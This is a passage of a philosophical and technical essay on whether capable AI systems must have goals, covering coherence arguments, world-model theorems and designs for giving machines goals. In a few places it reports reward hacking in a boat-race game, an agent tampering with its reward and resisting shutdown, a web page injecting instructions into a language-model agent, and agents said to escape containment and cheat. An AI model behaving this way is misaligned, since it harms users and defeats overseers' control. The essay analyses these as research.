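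The match holds only when comparing mathematical actions with each other, and Grietzer gives an exception. Suppose a billionaire promises $100 billion to mathematical research if the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The division would be trivial mathematics, but nothing else Lurie could do that afternoon would help the field as much.

Grietzer also rejects a strict line between means and ends, because good work leads to more good work. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, he takes that as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for itself, whereas someone who judges by consequences may conclude that it is only a means to health and comfort. He points out that people often defend research in quantum physics by mentioning the technology it has led to, without meaning that the research is valuable only for the technology.

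This is a fair description of how people argue, but mutual support is a poor guide to value. A blood feud also sustains itself. Each killing gives the other family a reason to kill and sharpens everyone's sense of what honour demands, so the families promote revenge vengefully. Grietzer says that his conditions for excellence are necessary but not sufficient, and that excellence usually comes with smaller things that people already value, such as clear proofs. But a feuding family might say that feuds also produce something people already value, such as courage.

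So something else has to distinguish mathematics from the feud. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on AI that draws on Aristotle, treats virtue as always relative to an end and warns that a stable character can equally aim at domination or deception.

### Does the mathematician have a goal?

A mathematician who sits down to prove a theorem has a represented goal. She keeps the statement in mind, tries an intermediate result because it might help, and drops it when it doesn't. If a colleague shows her that the theorem is false, she stops trying to prove it. Many of Grietzer's own examples involve such aims. His gymnasts practise flips to get better at flips, and his novelists revise chapters to improve their manuscripts.

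His claim is more plausible if it applies only to final goals that lie outside the activity and determine the purpose of everything in it. He puts it this way himself when he denies that actions are rational because people direct them at some final goal. No single theorem is a goal of this kind for the mathematician. After proving one she looks for another, and there is no state of the world in which mathematics is finished.

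A critic could still say that doing excellent mathematics is her final goal. In a philosophy dissertation, Whitton defends the view that the final end of practical reasoning is virtuous activity rather than some other state of affairs. If an activity can be an end, the disagreement with Grietzer is largely about the word "goal".

C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) distinguishes the *goal* of a game, which is what a player tries to achieve, from the *purpose* of playing. A climber's goal is to reach the top of a rock, but if her purpose is to climb, walking up the path round the back would not serve it. Nguyen calls this *striving play*, in which people take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Two friends may try as hard as they can to win a board game, yet choose not to read a strategy guide because an easy win would spoil the evening.

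The goal is temporary, but the player must actually have it. Falling over in Twister is funny only if people are trying to stay up. Similarly, the mathematician's purpose may be to do mathematics well, but she can't do that without trying to prove something. The comparison is limited, though, because part of the purpose of proving a theorem lies in the result. Other mathematicians may use the theorem for centuries, whereas hardly anyone cares who won a board game once it is over.

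### A practice as a utility function

Any behaviour fits some utility function if the function may rank whole histories, including the system's own actions. Grietzer concedes in his footnotes that one can describe eudaimonic deliberation this way, though he thinks the function would look unnatural. For virtues such as honesty he even sketches one. In symbols, it is

$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

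Here a is a possible action, x(a) is how honest that action is, and X is the total honesty of the agent's later actions. The agent takes the expected value of X. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower.

Suppose f, the score for honesty now, can't exceed 10, and g, the score for the future, can't exceed 3. A minister asks an adviser whether his scheme has failed, and it has. If she tells him bluntly, she scores 10 for honesty now but only 0.5 for the future, because he will stop consulting her. If she tells him tactfully, leaving out a few details, she scores 9 and 2.5. If she lies, she scores 1 for honesty now, and the future adds at most 3, even if the lie wins her a job in which she could speak honestly for twenty years. The totals are 10.5 for bluntness, 11.5 for tact and at most 4 for lying, so she answers tactfully. Without the limit on g, a good enough future could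 have justified the lie.

An agent that follows Grietzer's rule has to plan, and it represents its own future honesty as a goal. The rule importantly stops that goal from overriding honesty in the present, but the agent still has a goal.

The redescription also loses much of the usefulness of utility functions, which is that they help an observer predict outcomes. An observer who knows the adviser's function can predict little about the future of the ministry, and more about what she will refuse to do. Someone who simply wanted fewer lies in the world would tell one lie to prevent ten by other people, but the adviser would refuse because she would be the one lying.

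A comment on *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a utility function for human behaviour would also be extremely complex.

Grietzer goes further and argues that a quantity such as the total excellence of philosophy loses its meaning outside the practice. If Aristotle's work is the greatest philosophy, should one fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece so that it happens again? He thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, and that someone doing philosophy never needs to ask them. But a foundation dividing its money between philosophy and mathematics needs some way to compare the two.

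### Who pays for the mathematics

Mathematicians need salaries, offices and computers, and an AI mathematician would need computing power. If it simply wanted as much mathematics as possible, it might try to take over the planet to get more computing power. Grietzer replies that taking over a planet is not a mathematical action. An AI that promoted mathematics mathematically would try to influence the future only by producing excellent mathematics. He compares this to scientists, who can work together because they spread their beliefs through research rather than bribery or threats. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's claim that a community of scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably turn to such methods.

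This answer relies on a practice having natural limits, which Grietzer admits are hard to draw. A mathematician who picks up a pen to write a proof is presumably doing mathematics. It is less clear whether she is doing mathematics when she rides the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question arises when an AI searches the web for new papers. Grietzer thinks these questions are complex but not meaningless.

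He proposes to deal with them through *support practices*, such as fundraising, coaching and therapy, which have standards of their own. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without becoming part of it. MacIntyre dealt with a similar problem by distinguishing practices from institutions. Chess is a practice, but it needs institutions such as clubs, and clubs need money and status, which can corrupt the chess. The billionaire's offer to Lurie poses little difficulty for Grietzer's scheme, because long division can be excellent fundraising even when it is poor mathematics.

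However, a fundraiser plans in the ordinary way, by predicting which application is likely to bring in money and writing that one. Grietzer allows for this, and expects that trying to maximise a practice's future excellence will mostly be harmless as long as people choose only among appropriate kinds of support. He also recognises that support practices alone don't protect outsiders. His example is an AI marriage therapist on Mars that looks after its couple well, but harvests the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist.

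So he adds virtues that apply to every activity. A person or an AI should do mathematics, and raise money for it, kindly and honestly. He treats these virtues as practices too, because a kind person promotes kindness by kind means and kindness can spread that way. This works only if there is almost always an available action that is both very kind and good at promoting kindness. That is an empirical claim, and it may be false where liars and bullies usually win. His proposal also relies heavily on kindness to protect everyone else, because an AI devoted to mathematics alone would be restrained only by the uncertain boundary of what counts as mathematics.

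### Objections from readers

The essay seems to have drawn comments from readers but no formal replies. One reader of the newsletter edition of The Gradient asks what excellence would be for a machine. The reader argues that if a machine's nature is to optimise, the slogan becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If its nature is something else, the reader says, Grietzer needs to explain what that is and why it would lead to human virtues. The same reader complains that Grietzer imposes human standards on machines after objecting to outsiders who impose their standards on a practice. Another reader wonders whether the argument holds when many agents have to coordinate.

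The complaint about imposing standards is not very damaging, because engineers have to train a system towards something, and a new machine has no established practice for them to spoil. It is harder to show that human virtues would come naturally to a machine. Grietzer expects them to, because when honest action succeeds in promoting honesty, any process that reinforces success will also reinforce honest action. This prediction about how systems learn needs testing. Manifund's *Virtue-ethical rationality and training dynamics*, a funding proposal built on the same argument, outlines three to four months of work that would begin to test it.

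Grietzer also holds that an AI's deliberation must have the same form as the reasoning people use in their practices. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports part of his case, arguing that safety will depend largely on AIs rejecting dangerous actions as such, and less on their wanting the same long-term outcomes as people. But it argues that an AI's motives for rejecting such actions, such as seizing a data centre, need not be especially human, provided that the AI behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

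## Whether competence forces a system to have goals

Grietzer thinks that a rational AI could do without final goals, but some AI researchers have argued that any sufficiently competent system will end up with goals, whatever its designers intend. One argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes things it values, so any process that removes the waste will also make the system pursue something consistently. The other is that a system that can carry out many different tasks must know how its actions change the world.

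### The money pump

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can summarise an agent's preferences. They considered preferences between lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their four conditions, which are roughly these:

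- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that includes some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it still prefers X to Y after someone mixes a small enough chance of Z into X, and still prefers Y to Z after someone mixes a small enough chance of X into Z.

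An agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that it always prefers the lottery L with the higher expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(o_i)$$

where p is the probability of each outcome o.

People often break these conditions. Many would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first pair of options is the second pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each side, so this combination of preferences, which economists call the Allais paradox, violates independence.

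The usual argument for obeying the conditions is that an agent that breaks them can lose things and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it wants. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. It now has the same apple and 3 dollars less, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

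Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that any process strong enough to produce a very capable system should also remove wasteful behaviour that people can easily predict. The system would then appear to us to maximise expected utility. Arguments of this kind, known as *coherence arguments*, often continue with the claim that such a system would pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

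### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, based his objection on the point that Grietzer concedes, that some utility function fits any behaviour. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. For any history h of the world, let

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot always does in } h \text{ what it would in fact do} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

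The robot gets the highest possible utility just by twitching as it does, but only if the function scores the whole history at once. If the robot instead earned a point for each correct twitch, it might do better by breaking the pattern once to stop someone from switching it off, and so earn more points later.

Any behaviour can therefore count as coherent, so we cannot tell whether a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function. For the same reason, the utility functions researchers have fitted to language models' choices are informative only if they are fairly simple and predict new choices.

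Shah's construction also means that the agent with the apple may not have made a mistake, because it may have wanted exactly that series of swaps. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace compares this agent to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so a whole journey can be one.

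Letting the utility function rank only the state of the world at a single moment would forbid this, but it would also exclude some ordinary aims. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world in any one year need not show whether this has happened. A pianist who wants to play a whole piece would not be satisfied with playing the last bar and falsely remembering the rest.

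A better repair is to treat two histories as the same outcome if nobody would care about the difference. Two patterns of twitching would then count as one outcome, which would rule out Shah's function. But the conclusion would then depend on what people and other designers care about as well as on the mathematics.

### Goals as the shortest description

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection between utility and goals. Suppose he had to send someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would be much shorter than one that models the whole world and calculates which movement would maximise Shah's function, and it would predict the robot at least as well. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility, which is usually the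 best way to predict a chess program.

This is an attributed goal, like the one that Sutton's thermostat has for its owner, and some formal measures of goal-directedness develop the same idea. The idea is a good reason to ignore Shah's artificial utility function, but not a reason to think that competent systems must have a simple one. Fernandez expected this to be true of most systems more intelligent than people, but did not argue for it there. Shah replied that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, which gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world.

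### Pressure towards consistency

Grace argued that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, while the important question is what kind of behaviour is likely. She also thought that a system can look consistent from outside without being consistent inside. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

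Her more realistic example is a bot that buys you a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades you to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, then accepts a dollar off in exchange for limiting you to evenings. You now pay 6 dollars for something worse than you had for 5. One explanation is that the bot simply likes agreeing to things. But if it chooses by weighing memberships against money, and uses different weights each time, it is losing money that it values. The bot or its makers might correct this, or a more consistent bot might replace it.

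Grace expects systems to become more goal-directed as they correct inconsistencies in their choices. A creature that will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. Settling on a rate also makes it more effective, because it stops undoing its own work.

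She is cautious about how strong this pressure is, since people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. According to AI Impacts, a system will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to matter, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Even then, the system may find it easier to refuse one bad trade than to make all its preferences consistent.

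Richard Ngo objected, in the discussion under Grace's essay on LessWrong, that nobody knows what it means for a real system to be an expected-utility maximiser on the inside. He compared utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one can prove theorems about the points, such as that more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or tissues. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but not with designing a liver.

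Ngo's objection is serious for Grace because she needs preferences that are distinct from behaviour, but her own account of them relies on a tendency to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. However, the internal difference is clear enough to test in some cases. Outcome devaluation already distinguishes a planning rat from a habitual one. Experimenters could test the gym bot in a similar way, by changing how much it values money and seeing whether its choices change before it loses any more.

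In the same discussion, Shah agreed that coherence could explain how a system with weak goals comes to have stronger ones. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything at all. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things, and thought it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system would not. This seems right, because coherence arguments show how a system should arrange its preferences without giving it any. No trader can pump money out of a thermostat, for example, because it has no preferences about what it might lose.

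### An agent that cannot rank everything

Thornley attacks a different part of the argument, the claim that famous theorems prove that an agent violating the four conditions will suffer avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losing money or being exploited. Other theorems do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Connecting the four conditions with avoidable losses requires money-pump arguments, which rest on extra assumptions.

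Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No single utility function fits her preferences, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, she would have to prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album.

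A trader might try to exploit the gap. He offers her the album for her egg, then offers to return the egg for the album and 1 dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she could end up with the egg and a dollar less. But her preferences don't force her to accept both. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't take it back at the cost of a dollar, so she keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan backwards from the last one.

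This also weakens the case for the other conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Some readers complained that Thornley was quarrelling over the word "theorem", and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is plainly about coherence. That is a fair point about the title, but it doesn't answer his example. The policy would not help the agent with the apple, which would have to refuse a swap that it actively wants. Thornley also gives no reason to think that competent agents lack goals. The woman might go to great trouble to get her album back, and she would then be pursuing a goal without maximising expected utility.

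### What flexibility requires

Coherence arguments begin with what a system prefers. An argument from flexibility begins with what it can do.

Suppose a robot on a ten-by-ten grid can move north, south, east or west. If it always has to reach the same cell, it needs only a table with one move for each of the 100 cells. If someone can name any cell as the target, a table with a response for every current cell and every target has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. But a table of what the four moves do in each cell has only 100 × 4 = 400 entries, and the robot can use it to work out a route to any target. If a builder puts a wall between two neighbouring cells, only two of the 400 entries change, while the larger table may need many new responses. Like the planning rat, the robot needs more computation for this flexibility.

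The count shows that a world model can save a lot of memory, but not that the robot must have one. A neural network can compress the larger table instead of storing each response separately. On an open grid, the robot can follow a short rule: move east or west to the target's column, then north or south to its row. A robot with this rule compares no routes and has no separate record of what its moves do. Still, the rule works only because moving east takes the robot one column east. An observer who knows that moves always have the same effect can name neighbouring cells as targets, watch which moves the robot makes, and fill in most of the 400 entries.

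### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They present the result as an answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent is a policy that chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far, without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a set of alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer.

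Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They assume nothing about how engineers built or trained it, or whether its preferences are coherent.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices between two bets. Suppose she wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. She gives the robot a goal that involves pushing the door ten times. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times, and if it turns right first, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. She repeats this for every r from 0 to 10 and records only the robot's first turn.

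If the door opens 70% of the time, turning right is the better choice up to r = 6, where it succeeds 65% of the time. At r = 7, turning left becomes better, succeeding 62% of the time. A perfectly competent robot therefore switches from right to left at 7. The observer can infer from this switch, without looking inside the robot or testing the door, that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, she can build a complete world model.

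Real agents make mistakes, so the switch may come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate still satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ is the observer's estimate. For the door, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 100 steps gives an error of at most 7 percentage points. With goals of up to 1,000 steps, the limit is about 2 points. Rare events are much harder to recover. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the 100-step agent's estimate could be wrong by nearly five times the true probability, so even a competent agent may know little about it.

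They also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models when the agents did well on average. The models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance on a set of test goals.

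### The exception for agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved separately that such an agent can be perfect at its task without revealing anything about how likely its actions are to work. If its goal is to have the door open after its next move, it pushes the door as long as no other action is more likely to open it, whether pushing works 99% or 1% of the time. In the longer task, the agent's choice depends on how many times the door is likely to open, so the choice reveals the probability.

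An agent with a single fixed task may also need much less than a full model of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that the policies of agents optimal for just one reward do not contain full information about the environment. The mouse that learned its two turns by rote could be such an agent.

Adapting to new surroundings also takes different knowledge from adapting to new goals. Suppose a robot always sees smoke and hears an alarm together. To pursue various goals in that building, it may need to know only that the two occur together. But if someone disconnects the alarm, it matters whether the smoke was causing the alarm or the reverse. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate *causal* model.

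### Knowing without planning, and goals from outside

The theorem shows that a flexible agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan. The robot with 10,000 stored responses never predicts or compares anything, though an observer could learn much about the grid from its behaviour.

Santiago Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the proof may require little planning. He extended the theorem to agents that cannot see everything and may choose at random, provided they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. Without this condition, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The agent in his proof has to know which bet is better, but it does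 not have to know how to reach its goal. After the right first move it can wander at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually reach every state it needs. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that penalising slow agents might make the result false.

So the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's phrase "no model-free path to general agents" might suggest. Engineers can still train an agent without giving it a separate world model or a planner. But if the agent becomes good at enough long tasks, its policy will contain the information that a world model would hold.

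The theorem also concerns goals that someone gives to the agent. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes how proofs of this kind treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and recover the world model by varying the task. While the robot on the grid is carrying out a request, something in it must represent the requested cell, because it would move differently from the same starting point if the target were elsewhere. So even the robot with the 10,000-entry table represents a goal in a minimal sense. But that goal came from the person who named the cell, and the robot could stand still between requests and still meet every condition of the theorem.

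## Building goals into artificial systems, and designing systems without them

The robot on the grid had a goal only when someone named a cell. Engineers have other ways to give a machine a goal, and each way of storing the goal fails in a different way. Some researchers would rather build capable machines that have no goals of their own.

### A target for a search program

The oldest method is to write down a state of the world and have a program search for a way to reach it. In the eight-puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. A search program stores the finished arrangement and the legal moves. It works out which arrangements each move would produce, then which could follow those, until one matches the target, and it uses the moves that led there as its plan.

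The eight-puzzle has only 181,440 arrangements that a player can reach from a given start, but the fifteen-tile version has more than ten trillion. Programs therefore look at promising arrangements first. The A* method, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, gives each arrangement n the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of how many remain, such as the number of tiles out of place. The program always continues from the arrangement with the lowest score. If h never overestimates, the plan it finds is as short as any.

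The stored arrangement is a clear example of a represented goal. If someone replaces it, the program's next plan leads to the new arrangement without any retraining. The weakness is that nothing outside the target and the costs affects the plan. A household robot whose target is "the cup is on the table" has no reason to steer round a vase unless someone has included the vase in one of them. The plan also works only if the world stays as the program described it, so if a door closes halfway through, the program has to search again.

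### Intentions that save deliberation

A robot that looked for a new best plan whenever anything changed might never finish a task. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explained that people avoid this by forming intentions. They have limited time to think, and an intention saves them from reopening every question. Once a woman has decided to fly to Boston on Friday, she stops weighing whether to go and starts working out how to get to the airport. If a friend invites her to dinner at home that evening, she can turn it down without comparing it with the trip, because she can't sensibly intend to do both, even if she wants to.

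Engineers turned this into the *belief-desire-intention* architecture. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described an early example in 1987. Such a program keeps separate records of what it treats as true (beliefs), which outcomes it could pursue (desires) and which it has committed to (intentions). Programmers usually write a library of plans for it, and label each plan with the goal it serves and the circumstances it suits. The program updates its beliefs, picks a plan that fits, carries out the next step and checks again. It drops an intention once it has achieved the outcome or found it impossible.

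Suppose a delivery robot intends to take a parcel to room 12, and the lift breaks down. It drops the plan that used the lift but keeps the intention, and searches its plan library for another route. If its programmers wrote only the lift plan, the robot has no other plan to try.

It is also hard to decide how often the program should reconsider its plan. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 in a simulated world where opportunities to score points appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents finished a plan before thinking again, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and the cautious ones when it changed fast.

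### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning needs no stored target. The designer writes a *reward function*, a program that scores each step, or trains a neural network to predict how a person would score it. The learner then adjusts its policy to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer's choice of γ is part of the goal because it can change which action is best. Suppose a cleaning robot can either pick up a crumb for 1 point now or deal with a spill for 10 points twenty steps later. With γ at 0.9, the spill is worth about 1.2 points now, so the robot should go to the spill. With γ at 0.8, the spill is worth only about 0.1 points, so the robot should pick up the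 crumb.

The reward function and the discount factor γ are outside the policy, so engineers can delete them after training and the policy will still run. The policy may have learned something other than what the engineers meant to reward.

A policy can earn a lot of reward without doing what its designer wanted. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players.

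Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, worries about a more extreme failure, in which an AI takes control of its own reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare this to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get the fish, but an adult grizzly can take them from the trainer. An AI's reward is a number stored in a computer's memory. An agent that understood this, and had the means, would get the highest total by writing the largest possible number there and making sure nobody could switch the agent off. Bengio and colleagues call this the correct way for a reward-maximising agent to generalise from its training.

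That conclusion follows if the trained agent represents the number in memory as its goal. But it may have learned to aim for clean floors, or to follow a set of cleaning routines, and then it would gain nothing by changing the number.

### Can a reward express every goal?

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

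Their first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Preferences that meet these conditions fit a utility function over whole histories, and a designer can turn it into rewards by paying out the change in utility after every step. However, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Researchers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this takes a fifth condition. In terms of utility, it is

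$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where t · A means the step t followed by the history A. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. It can't reverse which future is better. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences fit a Markov reward, with discounts that may vary from step to step, exactly when they meet all five conditions.

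The fifth condition excludes some everyday preferences. A diner who prefers fish after white wine and beef after red violates it, because the better dish depends on the wine that came before.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward captures this task. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that the robot may end up in any cell. A reward that makes "always north" a best policy must then make north a best move in every cell. If "always east", "always south" and "always west" are to be equally good, east, south and west must also be best moves in every cell. All four moves are then tied everywhere, so a robot that wanders at random does just as well as one that keeps going straight.

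The designer can fix this by letting the robot observe its previous move along with its position, and giving it a reward of 1 for repeating that move. But such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. In nearly every setting they tried, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

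More memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average energy use to 10 units a trip.

| Plan | Earnings per trip | Energy per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 6 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it has to use C for half its trips, using B for the other half brings average energy use to 9 and earnings to 4, while using A earns only 2.5. The company now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further classes of task, including *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example would be never entering a room it could not leave.

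Bowling and colleagues say their result neither affirms nor refutes the hypothesis. They distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it to answer the objection that people are irrational. This is fair when people make mistakes, but wanting to limit average energy use is not a mistake, and having no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album is not obviously irrational. The hypothesis therefore holds for an important class of goals, but it seems false if "all goals" includes everything a sensible person might ask for.

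### An instruction to a language model

A user can give a language model a goal by writing it down. A program gives the model this instruction and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. These steps repeat until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

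The goal is stored as a sentence in that text, and the model selects actions by continuing the text. Bengio and colleagues point out that this can work even with a model trained only to imitate human writing, because its output is then a guess at what a person with that goal would write. Further training makes models follow instructions more reliably.

A designer who states a goal in ordinary language doesn't have to turn it into numbers, but ordinary language is imprecise. Bengio and colleagues give the example of telling a model to make only true statements. People given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, so a model that imitates people may too. The loop also mixes the user's instruction with text from elsewhere. If a web page contains "send the user's files to this address", the model may treat it as part of the task. During a long job, the program may shorten the record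 to make room and lose a condition the user set at the start.

Agents may also do things that no one asked for. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks.

### LeCun's planner with built-in costs

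Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a way to combine fast reactions with planning in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In the reactive mode, a perception module summarises the situation and a policy turns the summary directly into an action. In the planning mode, the system proposes a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict the states s₁ to s_T that would follow, and changes the sequence to reduce

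$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

where C is the cost of a state. It carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again.

The goals are in C, which has two parts. The first, which engineers build in and learning can't change, penalises states such as a low battery or damage to the robot. The second is a trainable *critic*, which estimates future built-in cost. Another module configures the system for the task at hand. Once the system has planned a task often enough, it can train the reactive policy to copy the plans.

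The two modes differ as the planning rat differs from the habitual one. If engineers suddenly set a large penalty for spilling water, only the planner would carry a full glass differently on the next attempt. But the planner may drop the glass to save time if its world model wrongly predicts that the glass will survive the fall. The built-in penalties can also omit something important, just as a reward function can.

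Researchers at Meta, including LeCun, tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mostly on internet video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. The researchers supplied the goal as a picture of the desired result, and the cost was the difference between the predicted state and that picture. The experiment therefore supports planning with a learned world model, but it doesn't test whether built-in costs can give a machine sensible goals over a lifetime.

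### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI needs goals that last a lifetime. He argued that people want tasks done, and that a large collection of specialised services could do them. A translation service, for example, may need extensive knowledge of the world to translate well, but its task is to turn one text into another with limited time and computing power. That task does not include influencing what readers do with the result.

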